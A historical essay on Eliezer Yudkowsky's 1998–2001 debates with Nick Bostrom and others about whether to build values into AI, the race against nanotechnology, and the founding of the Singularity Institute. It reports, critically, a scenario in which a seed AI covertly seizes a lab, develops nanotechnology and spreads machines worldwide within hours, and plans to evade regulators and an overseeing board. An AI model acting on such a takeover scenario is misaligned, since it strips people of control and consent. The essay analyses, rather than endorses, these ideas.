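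Yudkowsky's figure of 85% was his estimate of the chance that there is a point beyond which the logical goals are certain to win. He thought they were nearly certain to win even without such a point, so the other 15% is not his estimate of the chance that imposed goals survive. Neither figure covers whether the winning goals would be good for people, and he claimed no knowledge of that.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky cited humans as evidence, writing that slightly more intelligent people have long replaced the goals evolution gave them with their own. He added that he wouldn't hesitate to lose all of his own arbitrary goals.

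The claim that moral questions are questions of truth is doubtful. An AI that believes the Sun goes around the Earth will make bad predictions, which give it a reason to change its mind. But preferring happiness to sadness, or the reverse, doesn't lead an AI to make bad predictions. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this about happiness. When a correspondent, Keith Elis, observed that we prefer happiness only because we happen to like it better, Yudkowsky answered "Exactly", and compared blind hedonism to the creation myth. If other values are like this too, an AI can learn every fact without any of them giving it a goal.

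### Arbitrary by whose standard?

Broderick objected mainly to the wording of the Prime Directive. He asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence might regard as arbitrary, illogical or untruthful. The same person might judge differently at another time. His example was walking toward the horizon, which seems illogical and dangerous if you think you will fall off the edge of the world, but sensible once you know the world is round.

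Yudkowsky called it suicidal for programmers to throw in all the coercions they wanted on the grounds that nobody can really know anything. He said people should try to follow the directive and never deliberately violate it, though he didn't claim that following it was easy or even achievable. In a blunter version, he told programmers to use no coercions and no lies, triple-check the goal reasoning, make sure the AI knows it is fallible, and otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". He promised a different definition in the final edition, perhaps a more genteel version of this one.

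This is a reasonable answer about lies, because you can avoid telling an AI things you believe to be false without having a theory of truth. It works less well for arbitrary goals, because people rarely think their own goals are arbitrary. Lorrey, for example, thought he was giving the AI the greatest possible freedom, so a rule against deliberate violations would not have stopped him. Yudkowsky's test of pure logic excludes Lorrey's goal, but it may exclude every other goal too, and the dispute was over whether logic alone can produce any goal.

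The test also made it hard to choose the one starting goal the AI needed. Yudkowsky admitted on 15 September that an AI needs considerable intelligence to represent the reasons for a goal, let alone check them. He wrote that a goal simple enough for a very primitive AI was "almost certainly arbitrary".

### Bostrom and the definition of "human"

Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, thought people knew more about morality than Yudkowsky allowed. On 4 December 1998 he wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. Perhaps, he added, it was also morally better for people already alive to survive the Singularity. If so, their survival had to count in deciding how hard to push for the Singularity. He felt pretty sure that it was right to wait a year if the delay would dramatically increase everyone's chances of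 surviving.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he did not know torture was wrong. He gave at least a 90% probability that it was "not right", and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He saw no need to plan for human survival, because if saving people was really the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind the superintelligences, though it would not if it was wrong. He added that if morality doesn't bind them, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying it. In 2008 he remembered having missed a possibility very close to this one, which he had in fact noticed ten years earlier but not pursued.

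In a post of 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Bostrom's next message and answered it point by point. Bostrom was not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral. Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he didn't see why that should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognize good and bad, but whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how much weight it gave to morality in its plans. He therefore recommended building strong moral drives into superintelligences, and presumably linking those drives to a moral system that greatly valued human survival, since that would improve our own chances.

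Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal to program values into an AI "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that the AI would also have its own understanding of good and bad. If this conflicted with the programmed values, the AI might try to remove the source of the conflict, and Yudkowsky would have wanted to be very far away when it did.

Then Yudkowsky asked Bostrom to define "human". He imagined an overly rigid definition that kept people alive for trillions of years or more, "endlessly screaming", forbidden to upload (move their minds into computers) or even to relieve their own boredom. He didn't specify the definition, but suppose well-meaning programmers tell the AI to preserve every human, and define a human as a living body with a brain like ours. The AI follows the instruction exactly. It forbids uploading because that destroys the body, and it forbids changing the brain to prevent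 boredom because that might make it a different kind of brain. It also prevents suicide. Yudkowsky said he would rather have a quick death than have us create our own hells, which he thought people would inevitably do.

He expected other definitions to go wrong as well. He argued that any errors in the starting values would either cancel out as the AI developed, leaving it to make the correct moral choices, or amplify, making it both more intelligent and more insane. If they amplified, people would end up with twisted genies that obey every order, or in an unimaginable hell. He allowed a 1% chance that coercions on an AI could bring people to "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. But people would then have to give up enhancing their own intelligence or accept the same coercions themselves. He thought that making coercions last in humans would cut the odds by another factor of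 100, to one in ten thousand.

Bostrom had also written that we would want superintelligences to be kind to humans whether or not that was moral. Yudkowsky answered that we would not want to make sure of that, because it would be "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death" and more certainly evil. His certainty was odd, since he favored building a superintelligence because humans don't know what is right, and two days earlier he had not been certain that torture was wrong. Presumably he meant that it is wrong to decide how an AI will behave before anyone knows what is right. But someone who doesn't know whether human lives matter can't be sure that protecting them is evil.

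Bostrom (1998) replied on 7 December that a superintelligence could work out our moral system from how we use words such as "good" and "right", even if we had never defined it, and would understand how we intended it to apply to particular cases. He saw the task as defining a morality that valued our survival and our gradual change into posthumans, then giving the AI a strong desire to live by it. If we got it wrong, he admitted, "possibly we're fucked". But he thought the risk of endless screaming was slim and that safeguards could reduce it, perhaps including a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom wanted to climb aboard while it was still moving slowly and get into the driver's seat.

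This reply is partly right, because a mind that understands what we mean by "human" doesn't need a perfect definition from us. But Bostrom had just pointed out that understanding something is different from caring about it. The programmers would still have to make the AI want to do what they meant rather than what they literally said. In February 1999 Bostrom wrote that it seemed easy to avoid unintended consequences by giving the AI this desire. He did not explain how to specify it, and a programmer could get that specification wrong too.

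Bostrom would have favored human survival even if that were slightly immoral, simply because we want to survive. He didn't intend to vote for "our own martyrdom". He also gave an argument that he thought should persuade even Yudkowsky. The universe has enough resources to spare some for a few humans who refuse to upload, so protecting them would take relatively little and serve as a "moral insurance policy" in case human life turns out to have great value. Suppose that keeping humanity uses a millionth of everything a superintelligence could put to good use, and that humanity, if it has value, is worth a hundredth of the total. Protecting humanity is then worthwhile if there is more than about one chance in ten thousand that human life has value. The numbers are invented, but someone who said he didn't know whether human life had value could hardly put the chance much lower.

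Yudkowsky accepted this reasoning for AIs less intelligent than humans. On 28 February 1999 he wrote that he did not intend to let selfish, badly programmed ones wipe out humanity, because there would still be some probability that humans had moral value and that someone should have preserved them. When Bostrom asked whether he felt the same about AIs more intelligent than humans, Yudkowsky was content to let them make their own judgments, though he said he would actively oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity. He reasoned that an entity intelligent enough to do it without risking a horrible mistake would be able to do it despite his opposition.

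Other subscribers joined in. John Clark thought that hardwiring an AI's actions would only make it more likely to go insane. Bostrom agreed that coercion was the wrong method, and wanted to choose the AI's values so that it wouldn't want to hurt anyone: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." Brown (1998) agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on such a complex self-modifying system. But he thought building one was extremely dangerous, and asked why anyone should do it. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's plans answer that question only if one of them would probably work.

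### Would a mind want to lose its goals?

Anyone who argues that imposed goals fade has to explain why an AI would give them up. In February 1999 Bostrom wrote, in a message Yudkowsky quoted on the 23rd, that a being with a fundamental value by definition doesn't want to change it. Such a being would not try to get around its values, any more than Yudkowsky was trying to abolish his own survival instinct just because it came from evolution.

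This greatly changes the earlier calculation, which assumed that every rewrite was equally likely to drop a goal. An AI that wants to keep an imposed goal will check each rewrite for it, and a smarter AI will check better, so growing intelligence would help protect the goal. If the chance of losing the goal starts at 1% and halves with each rewrite, the chance of ever losing it stays below 2%, no matter how many rewrites follow.

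Yudkowsky replied that he *was* trying to abolish his survival instinct, because it was a product of evolution and so was unlikely to match what was right. He argued that a mind will prefer some goals to others as long as it isn't certain that they are all equally valid, since joy, for instance, is more likely to be good than pain. He also thought people change their fundamental values all the time, for example whenever they change religion. His own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and then to doing what is right.

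Bostrom answered that believing in the healing power of crystals is a factual mistake, not a value, so a New Age believer who gives it up hasn't changed his values. Yudkowsky's history may be similar. He was ready to give up his survival instinct because he already cared about doing what was right. An AI that had never cared about that would have no such reason to revise its goals. Bostrom also found "do what is right" suspiciously close to "do what is the best thing to do", which he called "entirely vacuous". Yudkowsky said the goal wasn't empty for him, because he would stop trying to bring about a Singularity if he thought it was wrong.

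Yudkowsky fairly asked Bostrom, in turn, to say which parts of a mind are its fundamental values. If they are just whatever doesn't change, then they don't change by definition, and we learn nothing about a real AI. He claimed that no mind has a part that never changes and always takes priority. He may have been right about humans, who hold conflicting values and don't always know which is stronger, but Bostrom's point applies best to an AI that uses one clear goal to judge every change it considers. How long an imposed goal lasts therefore depends on how the AI is built, whereas Yudkowsky had been nearly certain that such goals would not last in any AI humans could design.

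On 26 February Yudkowsky compared two imaginary AIs that differed only in where their goals came from. His "Bostrom's AI" starts with the goal of maximizing joy and no justification for it. His own AI works out from its general knowledge that pleasure is more likely than pain to be good. They make the same choices until each redesigns its goal system. Bostrom's AI may then decide that its unexplained goal is a fault in the old system and leave it out of the new one. Yudkowsky's AI can rebuild the goal if it loses it, because its reasons are spread through everything it knows.

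An AI can move a goal to a new design more easily if it knows the reasons for the goal. But in this story Bostrom's AI accepts a redesign without checking whether the new system will still maximize joy, supposedly its only goal. In the same discussion Billy Brown asked what would happen when an AI decided to improve its own goal system, and Bostrom replied, "Improve according to what standard?" Yudkowsky had thought of the redesign only on the day he posted his comparison, and admitted that it would have taken him completely by surprise a week earlier. He wrote that his own AI would shut down if it didn't think the change through. He also said that either AI would have urgently asked for advice before changing its goals if its designer had made even the slightest attempt to do the job right.

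By then Yudkowsky was prepared to drop goals from the design altogether. He thought superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems, because he saw goals as only one way of relating choices to a mind. Bostrom replied that intelligent behavior means purposeful action. A shrewd military commander might feel no emotion, but he still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

### Leaving the word out

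Yudkowsky was right that a misstated goal could be disastrous, and Bostrom gave him no definition of "human" that would remove the danger. But if you care about what happens to people, and the failures are equally bad, leaving human values out is better only when an AI without them is more likely to treat people well than an AI with them. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think an AI with built-in values was very unlikely to treat people well, but he had no estimate of how likely an AI without them was to do so. In *Singularity Analysis* he said he had no idea what goal a superintelligence would discover, although the experience of pleasure seemed to him the most plausible candidate.

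Yudkowsky didn't think human interests should settle the matter, but he told Bostrom that built-in values were a terrible idea even from the standpoint of "human allegiance", because he had no idea where they would lead. He didn't know where his own design would lead either. He hoped it would converge on the truth, but that would help people only if the truth was good for them. Even the 1% chance he gave built-in values supports Bostrom if the alternative really is extermination, since a 1% chance of paradise is better than none. Rejecting that argument requires thinking, as Yudkowsky did, that a failed attempt could be much worse than death.

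Bostrom proposed a compromise in February 1999. Programmers would give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value but leave them free to think about morality and, once they were intelligent enough, to change their own motives. If there is an objective morality, they should discover it and change their values despite the default. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that outcome to the debate, though he would be a lot happier if the programmers produced the same goals by giving the AI the right knowledge. He still worried that the AI might go insane if its built-in goals and the goals it reached by reasoning had different priorities.

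He had good reason to be happy with the default. It would do little lasting harm if he was right that imposed goals fade, and it might be the only thing protecting anyone if he was wrong. The remaining objections were that it might be badly written or that it might drive the AI insane, and he had no evidence that it would cause insanity.

By March Yudkowsky was drafting something close to a built-in rule himself. On the 25th he quoted an unpublished section of "Coding" that listed precautions to give the AI as items of knowledge. The AI was to keep them all forever, or as long as it could. He admitted that this "verges perilously close on an absolute command", but he expected its justification to disappear once the AI became superintelligent. Another precaution was to have a human review any tampering with the goal system, since a small error can amplify itself "because you won't want to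 change it back". Bostrom had made much the same point a month earlier. If an AI won't want to correct a mistaken goal, you can't rely on imposed goals to fade.

Yudkowsky was still recommending the Prime Directive in July 1999, when he referred a subscriber to "Coding" for the reasons Asimov's laws were "a really, really bad idea". By September 2000 he thought programmers could give an AI default goals in case life had no meaning. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was a design for an AI with benevolent goals.

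After this change, writers at the renamed Institute still worried about misstated goals, but they used that worry to support the opposite policy. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm agreed with the Yudkowsky of 1998 that it is difficult to specify what people want. But they thought a self-improving AI might become too powerful to stop and could be disastrous for humans if its goals differed from ours. On that view, the difficulty is a reason to work on the specification. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, which Yudkowsky had called "totally improbable" in 1998. If Armstrong is right, programmers who can't define "human" don't make an AI safe by leaving the word out, because the AI may still end up with a goal that has no place for humans. The solution Muehlhauser and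 Helm discussed requires someone to give the AI the right goals before it improves itself beyond human control.

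## 1999–2000: The race against nanotechnology and the founding of the Institute

By the end of 1998 Yudkowsky had admitted that he didn't know what a superintelligence would do to people. He still wanted one quickly, and in 1999 he drew up a plan based on his expectation that nanotechnology would wipe out humanity unless a superintelligence arrived first and prevented it. That seemed to be a reason to hurry whatever a superintelligence would do to people.

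A mailing list for people working toward the Singularity had started that March. According to a notice headed *LIST*, its members wanted to reach it "as fast as possible" and were to discuss practical efforts rather than debate the Singularity itself. Yudkowsky dated his plan to the early hours of 28 April, when he realized he might be able to map out the whole route.

### The deadline

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was far more likely to kill everyone through war than through the grey goo some people feared, tiny machines that escape and turn everything around them into copies of themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he made public on 1 January 2000, he predicted that powerful organizations would develop military nanotechnology as fast as they could, try to keep everyone else from getting it, and immediately use it for blackmail or attack. He thought most of the world's people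 would probably become casualties, and saw a significant chance that humanity would die out. He argued that nuclear weapons had built-in limits that made war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons had none of these limits.

He admitted that he could picture little of this in detail. He had found no account of the stages the technology would go through, what each stage would make possible, or how long the software would take to write. He found it hard to imagine his own reaction, let alone a government's.

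To find out how much time was left, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving by 2012, then moved that date to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. AI was about ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought money and effort could speed it up enough to win. Uploading was too far behind to catch up. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for AI because he thought it had to be ready by then, not because he thought those were the most likely dates.

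He said himself that his estimates were guesses, and he gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a very wide range for a deadline. By 2026 nobody had fought a war with nanotechnological weapons or built the machines needed to make them. The fear may still have been reasonable in 2000, but a plan that accepts large risks to meet a deadline needs better evidence for that deadline than these estimates.

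Other people on the Extropians list doubted that there was a race. In July 2000 a subscriber named Dan argued in *No nanotech before AI* that advanced nanotechnology would require AI, so it couldn't arrive first. On 12 July Yudkowsky suggested that nanotechnology might arrive gradually, because teams of engineers might have to assemble anything complicated by hand. He guessed that the first materials would cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram and that prices would then fall by a factor of ten each year. At that rate, a material that starts at a million dollars a gram takes nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram.

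A slow start for nanotechnology would have given people more warning, though high prices might not have stopped armies from buying it. Yudkowsky also expected computers to be the only product worth making at the early prices, and faster computers would have helped AI. He kept the deadline when he revised *The Singularitarian Principles* the following April.

### An industry first, then a mind

The surviving copy of the Plan dates from April 2001, but its main argument is probably unchanged from the original version. The table of contents that Yudkowsky posted with the announcement already has sections on opposition, deadlines and what to do if nanotechnology came first.

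In the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build. He had told the list in June 1999 that he needed massive computing hardware, volunteers who could write a new kind of software, and a computing community that wanted to do it. He was already designing a programming language for the purpose. The Plan set out an order for meeting these needs.

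1. The Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, would pay for a first version of the language, Flare, and of a general AI architecture, Aicore. Both would be open source, meaning that anyone could use and improve the code without charge.
2. Companies would use Aicore to write and debug ordinary business software. Yudkowsky pointed out that information technology took up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would make the system worth adopting.
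3. An industry would grow up around it, as one had around the Linux operating system, and thousands of outside programmers would improve the architecture for their own reasons.
4. A research team would then use all this to build Elisson, the seed AI from "Coding a Transhuman AI".

Business software was a sensible place to begin, because an AI that understands programs is a step toward one that can rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky's main precedent was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to chip design. He called it the only real attempt anyone had made at an artificial mind. He admitted that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was "a touch unrealistic", since he did not expect many users within four years, which left six years for the rest of the work.

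He imagined the last stage in detail. Once Elisson showed flashes of creativity and seemed to need only more computing power, the Institute would quietly rent the best supercomputer it could get. The AI would quickly pass human level and take over the project. It would use a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein-making machine in a small laboratory in the Institute's basement to develop full nanotechnology within about two days. Its nanomachines would spread unseen until there were enough "tiny guardians" to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

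So the superintelligence was supposed to prevent a nanotechnological war by getting the same technology first and using it on everybody. Yudkowsky (1999) had already described how "we ought to run things" in *>H*, a mailing-list post of 18 October. In the scenario he hoped for, the AI begins rewriting itself at 9 a.m. on 8 January 2008, takes control of the laboratory at 10 a.m., fills the atmosphere with its machines at 11 a.m., and brings about the Singularity at 2 p.m. The Institute has described the event as a test in its press release, and everything happens too quickly for anyone to panic.

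The Plan defined success as "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe" and take the next step. It defined complete failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. Yudkowsky added that most Singularitarians would want to share the result with as much of humanity as possible, and that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. But because a superintelligence is intelligent life, one that killed every human and survived would meet the definition of success, not complete failure. This fits the willingness to accept human extinction that Yudkowsky had expressed since 1998.

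### If the race was lost

Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. In that case, the priority would be a survival station, most likely in space, where some people could live indefinitely and have enough descendants to form a new society. It had to be ready before nanotechnological weapons were, and out of their range, so he wanted people to do as much of the design as possible in advance. He wrote that everyone would try to save the six billion people on Earth, but that the species had to come before any individual, himself included. He reasoned that as long as intelligence survived somewhere, someone would eventually write an AI.

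Yudkowsky thought the best preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI and wait for nanotechnology to supply a computer powerful enough to run it. His model was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. By his figures, Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, so it was roughly a billionth as smart but still won. He thought an AI with poor judgement might likewise improve itself by trying enormous numbers of changes. He didn't discuss what goals such a program might end up with, even though people would understand it less well than one they had designed carefully.

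If the invention led to nuclear war instead, he expected humanity to survive and face the same choice again ten to fifty years later. He therefore suggested keeping a record in Australia of what people knew about AI.

According to the *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, most of his fellow Singularitarians agreed that if the Singularity hadn't happened by 2030, the reason would probably be some disaster.

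Yudkowsky also saw governments as an obstacle. He didn't expect the United States to ban AI research outright, but he could imagine laws inconvenient enough to force the project to move to Australia or even China. He recommended keeping copies of everything in several countries. If a complete ban looked likely, he wrote, the programmers should be able to work anonymously using encrypted messages, and "we may need to go underground". He had already dropped the idea of running the final program on computers all over the Internet, mainly because it would attract regulators and protesters.

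Yudkowsky also feared interference from inside the Institute. His nightmare was that, with the seed AI nearly ready to run, the board of directors would lose its nerve and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws". He wanted the engineers to decide how to program the AI's goals, as they would any other technical matter. If the board got in their way, they could take the open-source code and start another institute. He trusted someone who understood the AI intimately not to do "anything blatantly suicidal". This assumed that an expert would recognize a suicidal design, and within a few years Yudkowsky thought he had failed to recognize one.

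### Why not hold the technology back?

Although Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably destroy the world, he opposed even regulating it, and gave his reasons in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He published the first full version on the same day as the Plan, but the surviving copy includes revisions up to 19 April 2001. He probably added the passages where he mentions Friendly AI, his later term for an AI designed to benefit people. His arguments against suppressing technology probably date from January 2000, because he makes them without mentioning Friendly AI and they fit the Plan closely.

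Yudkowsky argued that if the Western democracies slowed or banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He compared doing so to refusing to build nuclear weapons during the Second World War, which might have let Hitler win. He was willing to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, but thought it suicidal to stop developing them.

He also thought that fear of one technology would spread to all of them. He expected that anyone who persuaded Congress to pass a law on nanotechnology would soon get a broader one that also covered AI and brain enhancement. He thought people who favored different technologies had good reason to leave one another alone. He had seen arguments that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that AI would inevitably exterminate humanity, the reverse of his own view. If the two camps fought, he expected less farsighted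 people to end up in charge of both technologies.

About 150,000 people died each day, so if a superintelligence would end death, delaying it by a year would mean about 55 million more deaths. He also thought that any power strong enough to impose such a delay would drive the research into secrecy and make the eventual outcome worse.

Three months after he published the first version, *Wired* magazine printed the best-known argument for the other side. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had begun to worry in the autumn of 1998, after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant no longer developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.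 International agreements would enforce this through inspections like those for biological and chemical weapons.

Joy and Yudkowsky largely agreed about the danger of nanotechnology. But Joy considered intelligent machines dangerous too, so he could hardly accept one as the remedy. They also disagreed about whether a ban could work. Yudkowsky's doubts have some historical support, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program.

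Even an imperfect ban can be useful, however, especially on Yudkowsky's own estimates. He expected nanotechnology around 2010 and AI around 2020, so if restrictions in the richest countries had delayed nanotechnology by ten years, AI would have arrived at about the same time without being rushed. To counter this, he would have had to show that rogue states could make up most of the delay, but he didn't estimate how fast they could work. His warning that the same laws would soon be extended to AI is more plausible, but it is an argument against a ban only if AI is what people need.

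The truce between the two camps has a similar weakness. It makes sense if each camp might be wrong about the other's technology. But if one of the technologies will kill everyone, leaving its developers alone allows that to happen.

Yudkowsky's last reason was humility. He wrote that people shouldn't trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards, and that he couldn't presume to know better than those working on a dangerous technology. For all he knew, AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. But someone who takes this view should also hesitate to start a superintelligence in a basement without telling anyone.

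### The Institute

Yudkowsky did not want to be the founder. He wrote in the Plan that the job called for a personality he didn't have, and asked readers with energy, charisma and a talent for organization to get in touch. He estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving three years. Ideally, a donor would be rich enough that nobody had to worry about money.

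Yudkowsky found founders for the Institute within seven months. Timelines dates the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July 2000. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, signed his messages as its director, and Yudkowsky signed his as a research fellow. The Institute didn't take donations until April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status, so the founders presumably paid the early costs themselves, perhaps mostly Atkins, who was the one with a business career.

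The earliest dated statement of the Institute's purpose in the list posts is Yudkowsky's reply to Natasha Vita-More, an Extropian. She had asked whether the Institute meant to study the Singularity and ways of coping with machine intelligence, or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that he and his colleagues had refined their analysis until they knew this course was much more promising than any other, and that time was valuable. On 3 September Brian Atkins quoted the reply in full and added only that someone else's website was handling conferences and publicity. Atkins evidently shared the aim, but his message doesn't show whether he shared Yudkowsky's reasons.

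The Institute's official wording was gentler. Timelines quotes its tax returns for 2000 to 2006 as giving its main purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A nonprofit files its return after the year it covers, so this wording may date from 2001, when Yudkowsky was already working on Friendly AI. In a Foresight Institute notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky gave the long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI. The older emphasis lasted for years. An April 2004 blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quotes the Institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

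By then the Institute had long since abandoned the route in the Plan. On 18 May 2000 Yudkowsky had announced a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", declaring, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He concluded that a seed AI might take far fewer resources than he had thought. On 1 September, five weeks after the founding, he marked large parts of the Plan obsolete. He now thought the AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, with no open-source development for the time being. The old strategy became a fallback, though the Institute did start work on Flare in July 2001 before canceling it in 2003.

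In January Yudkowsky thought building a mind was too much work for any one project, but by September he thought a small team might manage it. Only the design on paper had changed in between; nobody had built a working seed AI. The smaller plan was cheaper and easier to keep quiet, but it excluded the thousands of outside programmers who might have noticed a mistake. It also meant that engineers could no longer copy the code and leave, which had been their main protection against a meddling board.

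### Safer than what?

Building a superintelligence quickly to forestall nanotechnology would make people safer only if they were more likely to survive the superintelligence. Yudkowsky argued in the *Principles* that they were. Sooner or later, he wrote, someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and intelligence at least "can have conscience", so people could rely on it not to be blindly destructive. The case for racing was supposed to avoid the question of what a superintelligence would do, but it relied on his old belief that a smarter mind would be a morally better one.

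To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first and a 40% chance if superintelligence does. Suppose also that hurrying gives a team a 70% chance of winning the race, while taking its time gives it a 50% chance.

| Choice | Chance of surviving a superintelligence | Overall chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurry | 40% | 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31% |
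| Go slowly, with no gain in safety | 40% | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% |
| Go slowly, with a safer design | 80% | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% |

If extra time doesn't make the AI safer, hurrying is right. If extra time raises the chance of surviving a superintelligence above 52%, going slowly is better, even though nanotechnology is then more likely to come first. If people are less likely to survive a superintelligence than nanotechnology, building the superintelligence first makes things worse. Yudkowsky still expected an AI to find the right goals by itself, so he saw little to gain from extra time.

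Yudkowsky's general method was to choose the action with the highest expected utility. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%, and another leads to them with probabilities of 20% and 45%. The first action is better only if the Singularity is more than twice as good as the war is bad. Using the method therefore requires assigning a value to the Singularity. A Singularity that kills everyone can't have the same value as one that makes everyone immortal, but Yudkowsky treated them as a single outcome. Given the threat of war, he wrote, people couldn't "afford to be picky, at all" about which kind they got.

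His own fallback plan gives a reason to be picky. He thought a space station might outlast a nanotechnological war, and that a nuclear war would leave enough people to start again. But nobody could count on hiding from a hostile superintelligence, which would have the same weapons and be far better at finding people.

A year's delay could be worthwhile despite the daily deaths. The 55 million people who would die in that year were a little under 1% of the world's population in 2000. If you count only people then alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by one percentage point, provided it doesn't raise some other risk by as much. Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in 1998 that a year's wait would be right if it dramatically improved everyone's chances, but on these figures even a small improvement would be enough.

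In October 2000 Yudkowsky was still counting the lives that an earlier Singularity would save, when he argued on the list for giving money to the Extropy Institute. He supposed that the Extropy Institute would spend a million dollars in total before the Singularity and make it come four days sooner. At 150,000 deaths a day, that would save 600,000 lives, or six for every ten dollars, and he doubted that the Red Cross could match that. Samantha Atkins, a subscriber but not a founder, hoped he was joking. It was not at all clear to her that reaching the Singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them, and she thought the work had to be much broader than racing toward it.

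Brian Atkins answered her on 24 October. He wrote that when Yudkowsky spoke of the Singularity, "he means a friendly one". Atkins thought discussions like those on the list made a friendly outcome more likely, because AI researchers working without them would do "clueless stuff" with a much higher chance of ending badly. His message shows that by then at least one of the founders believed the outcome depended on how people built the AI, though it is no evidence of what Sabine Atkins thought. A team that believes this needs some way to tell a friendly design from an unfriendly one, and the Plan had offered little beyond advice not to meddle.

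## 2000–2001: Friendly AI begins as a fallback plan

*That Tiny Note of Discord*, a post from the 2008 memoir, describes how Yudkowsky came to want a friendly design. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute's work, has a small part in the account. In 2000 Yudkowsky still believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. He concluded that nobody had a legitimate quarrel with anybody else over the Singularity, which pleased him because he found the idea of fighting over it unbearably stupid. Then he wondered whether some people might want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless.

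He answered that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, including respecting people's preferences. He had dismissed a similar point in 1997, but this time he considered what people would do if they wanted to live whether or not life has a meaning. They would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect their wish. They would have that reason before anyone knew whether life had a meaning, and their opposition could delay the work even if life turned out to have one.

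Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Suppose two projects would do equally well if life has a meaning, and score +10 each. If life has none, the first project's AI kills everyone and the second project's AI follows a fallback morality that leaves people alone. Someone who wants to live regardless scores the first of these outcomes at −50 and the second at 0. With *p* as the probability that life has a meaning:

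EU(no fallback) = *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × (−50)

EU(fallback) = *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0

The first term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the fallback is better by 50 × (1 − *p*), which is positive unless *p* is exactly 1. Yudkowsky had argued since 1997 that the meaningless case cancels when you decide whether to build a superintelligence. But the choice of which one to build depends on the meaningless case, because there the meaningful case cancels instead.

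This works only if the fallback does no harm when life has a meaning. If it loses even one point in that case, someone who is 99% sure that life has a meaning is better off without the fallback, since its expected gain is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and its expected loss is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Yudkowsky had warned for years that built-in values would drive an AI insane, which would lose far more than one point. So he had to find a way to give the AI values that would not interfere with its search for better ones.

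Then Yudkowsky thought about Atkins, who would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. He didn't want to taint the ethics of their cooperation, because he felt that people who help you out of altruism should actually be doing what they think they are doing. He could have said nothing, but his standing argument against that kind of temptation was that people are bad at deceiving each other and that someone might invent a reliable lie detector before the Singularity.

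Yudkowsky wanted to be fair to a donor and to patch what looked like a minor hole in an otherwise perfect theory, and he had no idea that the patch would be difficult. He had not decided that killing Atkins would be wrong if life had no meaning, and on his premises it wouldn't have been. He wrote in 2008 that his reasons hardly mattered compared with the fact that he had started working out in technical detail how to write a morality into an AI, without counting on the AI to discover one by itself.

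### The post of 14 September 2000

The memoir is the only source for the thought about Atkins, but a post from the time confirms that the design changed. On 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the Institute's founding, Yudkowsky answered Samantha Atkins, who had criticized his plans on the Extropians list. She thought his 1998 interim goal system said only that programmers must give an AI some initial goals. He denied this, but added that he now believed, "*unlike* my position of two years earlier", that programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if there turned out to be no "meaning of life".

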